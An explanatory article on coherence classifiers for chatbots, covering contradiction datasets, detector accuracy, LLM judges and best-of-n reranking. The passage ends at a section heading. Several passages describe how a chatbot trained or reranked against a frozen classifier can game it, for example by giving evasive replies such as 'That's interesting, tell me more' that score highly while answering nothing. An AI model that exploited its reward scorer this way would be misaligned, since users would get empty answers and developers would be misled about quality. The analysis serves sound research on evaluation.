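# Coherence classifiers as rewards and rerankers in dialogue systems, and the risk of gaming them

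## Why would a chatbot need an outside judge of coherence?

A coherence classifier is a model that scores how well a possible next reply fits the conversation so far, called the *context*. Developers train it separately from the chatbot, freeze it, and use its scores in one of two ways. They can have the chatbot draft several replies and send the user the one with the highest score, or they can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the chatbot learns to favour high-scoring replies.

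Chatbots learn much of their coherence, along with grammar and vocabulary, from enormous numbers of human conversations, in which people mostly make sense. They don't learn all of it, partly because of what the usual training objective measures and partly because the conversations a model learns from differ from the ones it later takes part in.

### What training on human replies leaves out

A dialogue model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given context. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a *policy*. The model builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

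In standard training, developers take a conversation between people, cut it off at some point, and adjust the model's parameters to make the utterance that really came next more probable. If U is the context and y₁ … y_T are the tokens of the human reply, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | U, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This sum includes only the tokens that a person wrote. Suppose a speaker has mentioned owning a dog and being allergic to cats, and now writes "I have to go home and feed my dog". If the model gives the last word a probability of 0.6, the loss for that word is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "puppy", a harmless variant, or to "cat", which makes no sense given what the speaker has just said.

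Over millions of examples, the model does learn that "cat" is unlikely after such a context. But it learns this only indirectly, from the word's absence, and a contradiction often differs from a sensible reply by a single common word. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) showed that a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could give high probability to text that contradicted itself. The paper's remedy adds a second term to the loss for replies labelled as contradictory. Each token in such a reply adds −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the penalty grows as the token becomes more probable. The method needs examples of what not to say, which ordinary conversation logs don't label. Coherence classifiers learn from the same kind of labelled data.

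### Replying to its own words

A chatbot is trained on conversations written entirely by people, but in use it writes half of the context itself. An odd reply on the second turn becomes part of the context for the fourth, and the model wasn't trained on contexts with that kind of oddity.

*Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the chatbot Blender. A user tells Blender that it forgot its phone, and Blender replies that it was so mad. The user then hands over the phone, but Blender replies that it cannot even get its phone back. When the researchers gave Blender a version of the scene written entirely by people, it answered sensibly.

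To measure the effect they took BART-base, a small pretrained text generator, and trained it further on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset with 18,430 training dialogues in which two people chat from an initial topic. Their test was *self-talk*: the model gets an opening line and then converses with itself, here for up to ten turns. At every turn a classifier trained to spot contradictions accepts or rejects the new reply. The *coherence rate* at turn k is

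c_k = (conversations in which the classifier accepts reply k) ÷ (all test conversations)

For comparison, the researchers also had the same model respond at each turn to the human-written context from the dataset. They gave a second BART model only the last utterance, both in training and in self-talk.

| Turn | Human-written context (%) | Model's own context, full history (%) | Model's own context, last utterance only (%) |
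|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 98.2 | 79.2 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 48.7 | 57.2 |
| 7 | 96.0 | 32.5 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 93.3 | 21.9 | 34.9 |

The first two columns come from the same model with the same parameters, so the fall from 93.3% to 21.9% is due to the context alone. The last column is surprising because the model with the full history is clearly better on the conventional offline test. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the real human replies are under the model, is 17.8 against 21.3 (lower is better). But from the fifth turn of self-talk on, the history has degraded, and a model that uses little of it does better.

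The low coherence rate in self-talk is hard to attribute to the lack of a human who could steer the conversation back on course. When Cui and colleagues had annotators chat with the full-history model, human raters scored the coherence of those conversations at 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 2, slightly below the 0.74 they gave to its self-talk. When the conversation started with more human-written turns, the coherence rate held up for the first few turns but then still dropped sharply.

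The researchers first tried to close the gap without a judge. During training, they replaced an utterance in the human-written context with the model's own attempt at it, which gave the model practice at continuing from a flawed history. The best version of this raised the coherence rate at turn 10 from 21.9% to 35.6%. Swapping in a random utterance from the dataset lowered it to 12.4%, so the model has to practice on the kind of mistakes it makes itself. Even with the best version, nearly two in three replies at turn 10 were still rejected, which is a fair argument for checking replies directly.

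### What counts as coherent

All these rates depend on a classifier that checks for contradiction, which is only part of what people mean when they call a conversation incoherent. For example, a user tells a chatbot that she is vegetarian and has four tomatoes to use up. The chatbot mentions that it has never baked anything. She then asks what to cook tonight.

"Stuff them with rice and herbs" would be a good reply. "Bake a tart, I make one every Sunday" answers her question but contradicts the chatbot's earlier remark, and "Stuff them with beef, since you love meat" contradicts hers. Both lack *consistency*, or agreement with what either speaker has already said. "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" is true and consistent with the conversation, but it has no *relevance* to her question. "Make a soup, tomatoes are a root vegetable" is relevant and consistent but false.

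Coherence here means that a reply fits its context, which includes being both relevant and consistent. Factual truth is a separate matter, since a reply can fit its context perfectly and still be wrong about the world. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had people mark every chatbot turn for 16 behaviours, with separate labels for contradicting oneself, contradicting the partner, ignoring what the user just said, bringing in unrelated information and getting facts wrong. Cui and colleagues trained their classifier on only two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction, so it had no basis for rejecting the reply about Lisbon. Their coherence rate therefore measures how often the classifier found no contradiction.

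### Does the problem survive in current models?

The BART figures describe a small model from 2022. They are not a reliable guide to contradiction rates in current assistants, which are far larger and get a good deal of further training after learning to predict text. The underlying weakness has become milder and changed form, but it remains.

The self-coherence category of the *MultiChallenge* benchmark (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is the closest current counterpart. It tests whether a model stays coherent with its own earlier replies and resists agreeing with the user unconditionally. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reviewed a year of results and found that models had made real gains at remembering user information and keeping to instructions, while self-coherence remained "stubbornly difficult". But the benchmark is hard by design. According to Scale Labs'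 leaderboard page, a conversation was included only if at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed on it. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model contradicts itself in an ordinary chat.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate for ordinary chats. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate replies within 150 logged conversations with real users, then used another language model to flag replies spoiled by something carried over from an earlier assistant reply, such as an invented fact or a setting from the wrong piece of code. It flagged 14.3% of turns, and at least one turn in 39.3% of conversations. When the researchers replaced the earlier assistant replies with filler text of the same length and regenerated the flagged turns in the three most common categories, all of those flags disappeared. This rules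 out length as the cause, but the result is partly built into the definition, since an error can hardly carry over from a reply that has been removed. They also found that keeping only the most recent exchange often gave answers as good as keeping the full history, much as the BART model given one utterance overtook the one given more context.

Deleting the chatbot's side of the history fixes some failures but causes others. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna. All five did worse when users supplied a task piece by piece over several turns than when they gave it all at once, with losses from 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model produce its final answer again, which raised scores by only 0.027 on average. On tasks with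 a right-or-wrong answer, it corrected 50.9% of the failures but turned 14.7% of the successes into failures, and for one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the overall effect was clearly negative. These scores measure task success, not coherence, but the same lesson applies. A model's earlier words sometimes mislead it and sometimes help it, so a rule that removes them all also removes the useful ones. Scale alone doesn't solve the problem either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models were no less prone to this. Letting a model reason at length before it answers did reduce the effect.

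Persona drift, in which a model stops sounding like the assistant it started as, is a looser kind of inconsistency. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" at points along a long coding session. With the session in their context, 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.30 points lower for assistant-like tone, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3, than they did after filler of the same length. The drift often appeared early and did not build up steadily. A classifier trained on contradictions might well miss it, because a change of tone is not in itself a contradiction.

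Self-talk has also stayed in use, but newer results suggest interpreting it with care. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had recent models debate copies of themselves, mostly for 20 turns, and each model settled into its own characteristic style and content, whatever the topic. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between language-model agents and found that agents dropped their assigned role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of cases, depending on the model and the domain. They argue that human users normally keep a conversation stable, and that this support is missing when two models talk. I read the BART ratings above as showing that the lack of a human made little difference for so weak a model. It could make a large difference for a current one, and a self-talk score might then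 overstate the problems a user would meet.

### A score that stands in for quality

If no fixed rule about the history works, the remaining option is to check each reply as it comes, which is what the classifier does. Its score can be used to choose among drafts or to train the chatbot. Choosing among drafts doesn't change the policy, so the chatbot is as likely as before to draft a contradiction, and the classifier only keeps some of those drafts from reaching the user. This method also requires several drafts for every reply sent. Training on the score changes the policy itself. Most of the extra work then happens before release, and afterwards the chatbot can answer with a single draft and no classifier.

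Choosing replies by the classifier's score and training on it both raise that score, but developers want conversations that people find coherent. The score is a *proxy score* for the *true quality*, which is usually the judgement of human readers. The two may agree well on an average reply, but choosing and training both favour the replies that score highest, and a high score can come from real coherence or from a mistake in the classifier. Because the classifier is frozen, the same mistake can be exploited every time. A chatbot that replied "That's interesting, tell me more" on every turn could get a nearly perfect score even from a contradiction detector that made no mistakes, since that reply contradicts almost nothing.

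## How is a coherence classifier built, and how accurate is it?

Contradiction detectors make mistakes, and many of these come from their training examples. The models themselves are fairly standard. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which represents a text as vectors (lists of numbers). They add a small output layer that turns the vectors into a score, then train the whole model on replies labelled good or bad.

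A typical design comes from Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Effective Context-Response Matching Model with Self-Supervised Tasks for Retrieval-based Dialogues*. They join the context and a candidate reply into one sequence, with markers between the turns, and BERT condenses it into a single vector h. The output layer then computes the score

g = σ(W₂ · tanh(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights, tanh is a standard nonlinear function, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a reply that fits and 0 for one that doesn't, training minimises

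loss = −y log g − (1 − y) log(1 − g)

A fitting reply that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. This formula isn't specific to coherence, so the model learns whatever best separates the good examples from the bad ones. If the bad ones happen to be shorter or blunter, it learns to give lower scores to short or blunt replies.

### Replies from the wrong conversation

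The cheapest way to get labels is to generate them without annotators. Any log of human conversations supplies good replies, and a program can make bad ones by swapping in utterances from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues trained their model to find the one utterance in a dialogue that a program had replaced at random. They also trained it to score a pair of utterances by the same speaker in one conversation higher, by a fixed margin, than a pair that included an utterance from a different conversation. With these and two similar training tasks, the model picked the real reply out of ten candidates in technical-support chats 2.9 percentage points more often than the previous best method.

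*WeaSuL* (Khandelwal, 2021) used such examples to help build a reward for reinforcement learning. Its coherence module learns to distinguish real replies from random substitutes and from replies with their word pairs shuffled. Khandelwal trained this module together with the chatbot, whereas the classifier is usually separate.

Random substitutes train a classifier to check the topic. If the vegetarian with four tomatoes asks what to cook and the substitute is "My brother plays the drums", a classifier can reject it because it has nothing to do with food. The same check would pass "Bake a tart, I make one every Sunday", even though the chatbot has just said that it has never baked. Some labels are also wrong, because a random utterance such as "That sounds lovely!" fits many contexts. Shuffled words train a classifier to recognise broken English, which is of limited use with a chatbot that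 writes fluently.

In *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019) tried to include contradictions in such automatic data. They treated coherence as *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They used conversations from Persona-Chat, in which each speaker plays an assigned character. They labelled the real next reply as entailment, and random utterances and stock phrases such as "I don't know" as neutral. For contradictions, they strung together random words from the conversation and borrowed contradictory sentence pairs from a general-purpose NLI dataset. The resulting dataset, InferConvAI, has 1.1 million pairs.

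The resulting classifiers agreed poorly with people. The better one matched the label derived from human ratings for 55.3% of chatbot replies to Reddit conversations and 49.8% of replies to conversations from film subtitles, compared with a third for random guessing among the three labels. It often classed off-topic replies as neutral, and people rated the replies it classed as neutral lower than those it classed as contradictions, so blocking only contradictions would let through the replies people liked least.

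### Contradictions derived from personas

In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) wanted contradictions that sound like things people say. They also started from Persona-Chat, where a few sentences such as "I have a pet dog" describe each character. Annotators reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a *triple* such as (i, have_pet, dog), and a program attached the same triples to utterances that closely matched them.

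The labels then follow from the triples. Two sentences with the same triple count as entailment. The program finds or makes contradictions in three ways:

- It changes the relation, so that a sentence about liking to cook meets one about disliking it.
- It changes the entity, so that "short" meets "tall".
- It changes a number, so that three sisters become four.

The training set has 310,110 pairs, of which 110,110 are contradictions, and 71% of those come from changing the entity. Three people judged each of the 16,500 pairs in the test set, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of the three agreed with the automatic label. That left 12,376 pairs, so the automatic label failed this fairly lenient check a quarter of the time.

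The best model reached 88.2% accuracy on the full test set and 92.5% on the pairs that survived the check. One model scored 90.0% on those same pairs when trained on Dialogue NLI, but only 47.0% when trained on a well-known NLI dataset written from image captions. The ability to spot contradictions in captions evidently transfers poorly to chat.

Dialogue NLI mostly covers pets, jobs, hobbies and families, so a classifier trained on it learns little about anything else. The researchers also define contradiction loosely, as any two statements that the same character is unlikely to make both of. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count, although some people are both. They also assume that every contradiction occurs within a single pair of sentences. A speaker who mentions a brother, then a sister, and later writes "my parents only had two children" has contradicted herself, but no two of those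 three sentences conflict.

### Contradictions written by people

In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) paid people to write contradictions for DECODE, which became the usual training dataset for contradiction detectors. Annotators received the beginning of a real dialogue and added one or two utterances, so that the last one contradicted something its speaker had said. They also marked the utterances that it contradicted. In one example, a speaker hopes that the other will stay in touch with some old friends, then advises forgetting about them, a contradiction that swapping persona facts would not produce.

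Annotators had to pass a short test, and each could contribute at most 20 examples, which kept any one person's habits from dominating the data. They wrote 17,713 contradictory dialogues. For 4,121 of these, three other annotators all agreed there was a contradiction, and the researchers reserved those for development and testing, so the training data are unverified. To balance the set, the researchers added an equal number of ordinary dialogues of similar length from the same sources.

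Because of that last step, the contradictory endings in DECODE come from people who were trying to contradict themselves, while the consistent endings come from people who were just chatting. The two may well differ in wording and tone, and a model can learn to tell them apart by that difference, without comparing the reply to the earlier turns.

### Two ways to read the history

Nie and colleagues built two kinds of detector from this data. The first reads the whole history at once. If u₀ … uₙ₋₁ are the earlier utterances, uₙ is the reply and f is the trained model, the probability of a contradiction is

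p = f([u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁], uₙ)

The second compares the reply with one earlier utterance at a time, using only utterances by the same speaker, and keeps the highest result:

p = max f(uᵢ, uₙ), over all earlier uᵢ by the speaker of uₙ

Either detector reports a contradiction if p is above 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of both designs, using RoBERTa trained on DECODE.

| Test | Whole history at once (%) | One utterance at a time (%) |
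|---|---|---|
| Human-written dialogues (main test) | 96.85 | 93.19 |
| Human–bot dialogues | 70.03 | 84.69 |
| Human-written, contradicted turns removed | 34.4 | 78.4 |

Reading everything at once does better on the main test but worse on conversations between people and chatbots. For this second test, crowdworkers talked to a range of chatbots and marked any reply in which the bot contradicted itself. The test uses 764 of these dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction.

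The last row explains the reversal. The researchers took the contradictory test dialogues and deleted the turns that the final reply contradicted, leaving the reply itself unchanged. The right answer for every one of these dialogues is therefore "no contradiction". A detector that compares the reply with the history should now give that answer, but one that has learned to recognise the style of deliberately contradictory messages would still report a contradiction. The detector that takes the whole dialogue as a single input did so in 65.6% of cases, so much of its 96.85% accuracy must come from superficial cues.

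Comparing one utterance at a time helps a good deal, but this detector still raised a false alarm in 21.6% of the edited dialogues. Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in long conversations, because one mistaken comparison is enough to flag a reply. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a reply would be 4.9% after five earlier utterances and 18.2% after twenty. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

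The detector also can't check whether a reply contradicts the user, because it compares the reply only with the chatbot's own earlier remarks. When the chatbot tells our vegetarian "Stuff them with beef, since you love meat", the detector doesn't take into account her statement that she is vegetarian. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't follow reasoning from one speaker to the other. A classifier that read the whole history would see her statement, but training on DECODE would give it little practice at catching replies that misremember the partner, because the dataset consists of people contradicting themselves. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, looked for an existing classifier that detects contradictions of the partner and found none.

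Training data and the base model also affected accuracy. With the one-at-a-time design, RoBERTa reached 84.69% on human–bot dialogues when trained on DECODE, 75.26% when trained on Dialogue NLI, and 73.17% when trained on two general-purpose NLI datasets. BART did slightly better than RoBERTa on the main test (94.47%) but clearly worse on human–bot dialogues (79.19%). A high score on human-written contradictions is therefore a poor guide to which detector will work best on a chatbot.

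### Chatbots contradict themselves differently

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) studied this gap in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*. They collected 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies from eight chatbots, including ChatGPT. To provoke contradictions, they used conversations that ended with a follow-up question about something the chatbot's side had said earlier. They then trained one RoBERTa detector on DECODE and another on an equal number of examples from their own collection, excluding replies from the chatbot they were about to test.

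The detector trained on DECODE scored 95.2% on human-written contradictions and between 54.0% and 65.5% on the chatbots' replies, depending on the chatbot. Random guessing would score 50%. The detector trained on chatbot replies scored 69.0% to 80.0% on the same chatbot tests and 84.2% on the human-written contradictions.

Chatbots sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply. One wrote that it had been to a place before and really liked it, then added that the place was in a country it had never visited. For seven of the eight chatbots, at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictory replies contained this kind of conflict. The researchers found none in 200 contradictory utterances from DECODE, written by people who had been asked to contradict themselves.

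People also agree less often about contradictions by chatbots. When at least one annotator saw a contradiction, the other two both agreed in 78.4% of cases for human-written utterances but in only 30.4% for the chatbots' replies. For example, a speaker who has just had a promising interview explains that it went well because "they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction unless the speaker means a second interview. Part of the detector's apparent error on such replies comes from disagreement among the annotators whose labels define the right answer, and no classifier can remove that disagreement.

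This probably explains some of the difference between Sato's results and the 84.69% above. Nie's human–bot test contains only replies whose labels three additional annotators had verified, while Sato's team counted a reply as contradictory if two out of three people thought so. On Nie's human–bot test, Sato and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the detector trained on DECODE (74.9%) and their own (78.7%).

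### When contradictions are rare

All these accuracy figures come from tests in which half the replies are contradictions. Chatbots contradict themselves far less often, so in actual use a larger share of the replies a classifier flags will be false alarms.

Nie and colleagues also ran their best detector on the full human–bot conversations, where 381 of 8,933 utterances were contradictions, or 4.3%. The detector's *recall*, the share of real contradictions that it caught, was 74.3%. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that were right, was only 23.9%. The underlying counts follow from these numbers:

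- It caught 0.743 × 381 ≈ 283 contradictions and missed about 98.
- It raised 283 ÷ 0.239 ≈ 1,182 alarms in total.
- About 1,182 − 283 = 899 of those alarms were false.
- There were 8,933 − 381 = 8,552 utterances without a contradiction, so the false-alarm rate was 899 ÷ 8,552 ≈ 10.5%.

The detector wrongly flags about one good utterance in ten, which doesn't sound terrible. But good utterances outnumber contradictions by more than 22 to 1, so the false alarms outnumber the correct ones by about 3 to 1. The overall accuracy works out at 88.8%, which is lower than the 95.7% that a program would get by never raising an alarm at all. (The description of the data leaves some doubt about whether the 8,933 include the human side of the conversations. The reported 95.7% baseline does use 8,933 as the total.)

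More generally, if π is the share of replies that are contradictions, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + a(1 − π))

The same detector would have a precision of 87.6% if π were 50%, and 6.7% if π were 1%. The conversations in this test had, if anything, more contradictions than usual, because some of the crowdworkers were told to goad the bots into contradicting themselves. So as a chatbot improves and contradicts itself less often, the same detector's flags can become less reliable.

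How much this matters depends on the use. A developer choosing among several drafts needs the detector to rank better drafts above worse ones, and a wrongly rejected draft matters little if another good one is available. AUC is a closer measure of this ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen contradiction gets a higher contradiction score than a randomly chosen consistent utterance, and the detector reached 87.2%. AUC is still only a rough guide, because the two utterances usually come from different conversations, while a chatbot's drafts all answer the same context and may be very similar. False alarms are more of a concern when the score is used for training, since each one penalises the chatbot for a reply that was fine.

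### Language models as judges

Many developers now prompt a large language model instead of training a classifier. They give it the conversation, the reply and a description of the fault to look for, a set-up known as an *LLM judge*. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses one on the grounds that pretrained classifiers may miss nuanced contradictions. A judge can also check for faults that have no training set. To catch the beef recipe, the developer only has to ask the judge whether the reply contradicts anything the user has said.

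Early comparisons gave mixed results. Finch and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 and several specialised classifiers, including a detector trained on DECODE, on 1,634 replies from real conversations between students and chatbots. ChatGPT often did better than the specialised models, but no model came close enough to human annotators to be satisfactory. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) found that LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, was no better than BERT or RoBERTa at detecting contradictory dialogues until the researchers trained it for the task.

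*Dialogue You Can Trust* (2024) reports a more favourable result, with GPT-4o nearly as accurate as people at spotting self-contradictions. However, when the human judges disagreed, the researchers counted whichever judgement matched the model's as correct. This makes the model look better, especially on contradictions, where people disagree a lot.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT and T5 detectors trained on DECODE with larger models given only an instruction. The researchers made small edits to DECODE's test dialogues, such as using a synonym, casual wording or a less familiar name, or adding "not". Human annotators checked whether each edit changed the right answer. The researchers then counted how often a model went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after an edit.

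| Model | Average over 17 kinds of edit (%) | Negation (%) | Casual style (%) | Less familiar names and places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (trained) | 8.8 | 29.0 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| T5 (trained) | 7.8 | 31.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 8.3 | 31.0 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B (prompted) | 5.1 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 (prompted) | 8.4 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 18.5 |

Llama 3.1 was the steadiest, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about as well on average as BERT, which has only 110 million parameters. With roughly 100 examples for each kind of edit, small differences in the table mean little. All the models had a large weakness with negation, which matters because a negation is often what turns a consistent reply into a contradiction. Annotators found that 41% of these edits changed the right answer, so in those cases a model had to change its verdict to stay correct.

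These percentages measure steadiness, so a model that is wrong both before and after an edit counts as steady. The trained detectors, BERT and T5, also had an advantage because they learned from DECODE and the test dialogues came from the same source. The prompted models might have a clearer lead on replies written by chatbots, where Sato's team found that detectors trained on DECODE did badly. GPT-5 is no longer current, so the table may understate what today's judges can do.

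Broader notions of coherence are also hard to judge. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that talk with users, uses an LLM judge to rate whether each turn follows from what came before and whether the agent steers the conversation towards solving the problem. The judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.51 for coherence and 0.70 for how natural the dialogue sounded.

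Prompting a language model to judge coherence still involves choosing bad examples. *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2026) has a language model judge the coherence of its own replies after seeing three demonstrations, each with an utterance from an unrelated conversation as the negative example. WeaSuL used the same kind of negative example, which illustrates a change of topic but not a contradiction.

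Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, argue that LLM judges are unreliable over long histories, miss many paraphrased and numerical contradictions, and can give different verdicts on the same conversation. In their alternative, a language model extracts the facts stated in each turn, in a form similar to Dialogue NLI's triples, and labels each property as allowing one value or several. Fixed rules then compare the new facts with the stored ones, looking for reversed relations, opposites and changed numbers. They report that this method agrees more closely with human ratings than existing evaluators do and has better recall of contradictions many turns apart. Once the facts have been extracted, the verdict is reproducible, and it identifies the earlier statement that the reply conflicts with. However, an extraction error can hide a real contradiction or create a false one.

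## How does the classifier choose among candidate replies?

At every turn, the chatbot generates n candidate replies to the same context, the classifier scores each one, and the program sends the user the reply with the highest score. This method is usually called *reranking* or *best-of-n*.

*PICK* (2023), a reranking method for chatbots that answer from a supplied text, writes the last step as

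reply = argmax μ(Cᵢ), over the candidates C₁ … Cᵣ

where μ is any ready-made scorer. A chatbot that generates several candidates without a reranker normally sends the one to which it gives the highest probability. That is also a way of choosing, but a reply can be very probable and still contradict the conversation.

### Three selection rules

The simplest rule, which Cui and colleagues used, is to pick the candidate with the highest classifier score and ignore everything else. An evasive reply therefore beats a good one if it scores even a hundredth of a point higher.

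Another option is to count the chatbot's own probability as well. Ruan, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Diversity for End-to-End Conversation Response Generation*, ranked drafts by

score = log p + λ log c

Here p is the probability that the chatbot gives the reply, c is the classifier's probability that the reply fits the context, and λ is a weight, set to 10. At that weight, a reply with c = 0.9 loses about 1 point and a reply with c = 0.1 loses about 23. The classifier learned to tell real replies from randomly shuffled ones, so c mostly reflects whether the reply matches the topic of the context.

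The first term keeps the choice close to what the chatbot would have said anyway, but it has a bias of its own, because stock phrases tend to be very probable. *System X* (2026) includes a test in which a language model has to pick the real customer-service reply out of 100 candidates. Ranking by raw probability strongly favoured phrases like "is there anything else I can help you with?". The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the log-probability of the same reply after an empty conversation:

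log p(reply | context) − log p(reply | empty conversation)

A stock phrase is about as probable without the context as with it, so this score helps it much less than it helps a reply that depends on the context.

The last rule uses the classifier only as a filter. The program blocks every draft whose contradiction probability is above a threshold and ranks the rest by another criterion, such as the probability the chatbot gave them. Nie and colleagues suggested strict blocking as a use for their detector, which raised many false alarms but caught about three quarters of the real contradictions. Blocking also suits an LLM judge that gives a verdict instead of a graded score. The judge in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* lists the earlier lines that a new line conflicts with, so all drafts with an empty list are tied. The developer also has to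 choose a fallback for when the filter blocks every draft, such as generating more drafts, sending the least bad one or using a stock phrase.

Suppose the chatbot in the tomato conversation drafts five replies when asked what to cook tonight. The classifier is a contradiction detector, and its score is the probability that a reply contains no contradiction. All the numbers are invented.

| Draft | Log-probability | Classifier score | Weighted sum (λ = 10) |
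|---|---|---|---|
| "Bake a tart, I make one every Sunday" | −9.0 | 0.04 | −41.2 |
| "Try a tart, I bake one most Sundays" | −9.5 | 0.05 | −39.5 |
| "Stuff them with beef, since you love meat" | −11.0 | 0.60 | −16.1 |
| "Stuff them with rice and herbs" | −14.0 | 0.90 | −15.1 |
| "That's interesting, tell me more" | −17.0 | 0.99 | −17.1 |

"That's interesting, tell me more" has the highest classifier score because it contradicts nothing, but it doesn't answer the question. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both tarts, but the most probable remaining draft is the beef recipe, which is unsuitable for a vegetarian. The weighted sum selects the rice and herbs, the only good reply of the five.

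It does so only because of the value of λ. With λ below about 0.7, the weighted sum would pick the first tart. Between 0.7 and 7.4 it would pick the beef, and above about 31 it would pick the evasive reply. The right weight depends on the chatbot and the classifier, so a developer needs human-rated conversations to set it.

### Where the drafts come from

No selection rule can find a good reply if all the drafts share the same fault. If the chatbot had written only the two replies about tarts, it would have sent one of them under either the highest-score or the weighted-sum rule, and the threshold would have left it with nothing to send.

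This happens often with *beam search*, a common way of generating several replies at once. The program extends a few partial replies by one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones after each step. The resulting replies tend to share most of their words. The alternative is *sampling*, in which the program draws each token at random according to the chatbot's probabilities. It usually excludes unlikely tokens by keeping only the k most probable ones (*top-k sampling*) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (*nucleus sampling*).

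Nie and colleagues tested reranking with beam search and with top-k sampling on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Half of the contexts they used had previously led to a contradiction. With ten beams, reranking lowered the share of replies that their contradiction detector flagged from 38.1% to 22.7%. With top-k sampling, the share fell from 29.0% to 1.1%. When the detector flagged the top reply from beam search, it often flagged the others too, because they were slight rewordings of the first. These figures overstate the improvement because the same detector chose the replies and counted the contradictions. Human judges saw a much smaller improvement from reranking the sampled replies.

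Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, examined the drafts without a reranker. They turned sentence pairs from an NLI dataset into short exchanges that end in a yes-or-no question. In one, the chatbot has said it is in North Carolina, and the user asks, "Aren't you in South Carolina?" A separate classifier sorted the chatbot's answers into yes and no. The table gives the results for ten drafts from the 3-billion-parameter Blender, on questions where the consistent answer was no. The last column is the product of the other two.

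| Method | Questions with at least one consistent draft (%) | Consistent drafts, within those questions (%) | Consistent drafts, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 76.8 | 73.7 | 56.6 |
| Diverse beam search | 98.1 | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| Nucleus sampling | 99.4 | 46.2 | 45.9 |

Beam search produced the most consistent drafts overall, but on 23.2% of the questions all ten drafts were contradictory, so even a perfect classifier would have had no consistent draft to choose. If each draft had an independent 56.6% chance of being consistent, all ten would be contradictory on only about one question in 4,000. Beam search's drafts for the same question evidently tend to be all consistent or all contradictory. Diverse beam search, which pushes the candidates to differ from one another, and nucleus sampling almost always produced at least one consistent draft.

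More than half of the sampled drafts were contradictions, so sampling relies more on the classifier to recognise them and leaves fewer consistent drafts to choose from on other grounds, such as relevance. Widening the beam has a similar effect. With 40 beams, a small version of the chatbot DialoGPT produced at least one consistent draft for every question, but on questions that called for a denial, only 58% of its drafts were consistent, against 67% with ten beams. Unlikelihood training, which penalises a model for contradictory replies, had the opposite effect. At its strongest setting, it raised the share of consistent drafts to 96.8% in lists that had at least one, though 6.3% of lists still had none.

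Yes-or-no questions are a narrow test, with only two possible answers. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) used an NLI model to measure how much sets of replies differed in meaning in more open conversation. Beam search produced much less diverse sets than nucleus sampling, even when the researchers could swap in replacements from a list of 25 beams. Ruan and colleagues got varied replies by giving their model a random vector as an extra input. They drew 50 vectors, ran a small beam search from each and kept only the top result from each search.

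### What reranking achieved in experiments

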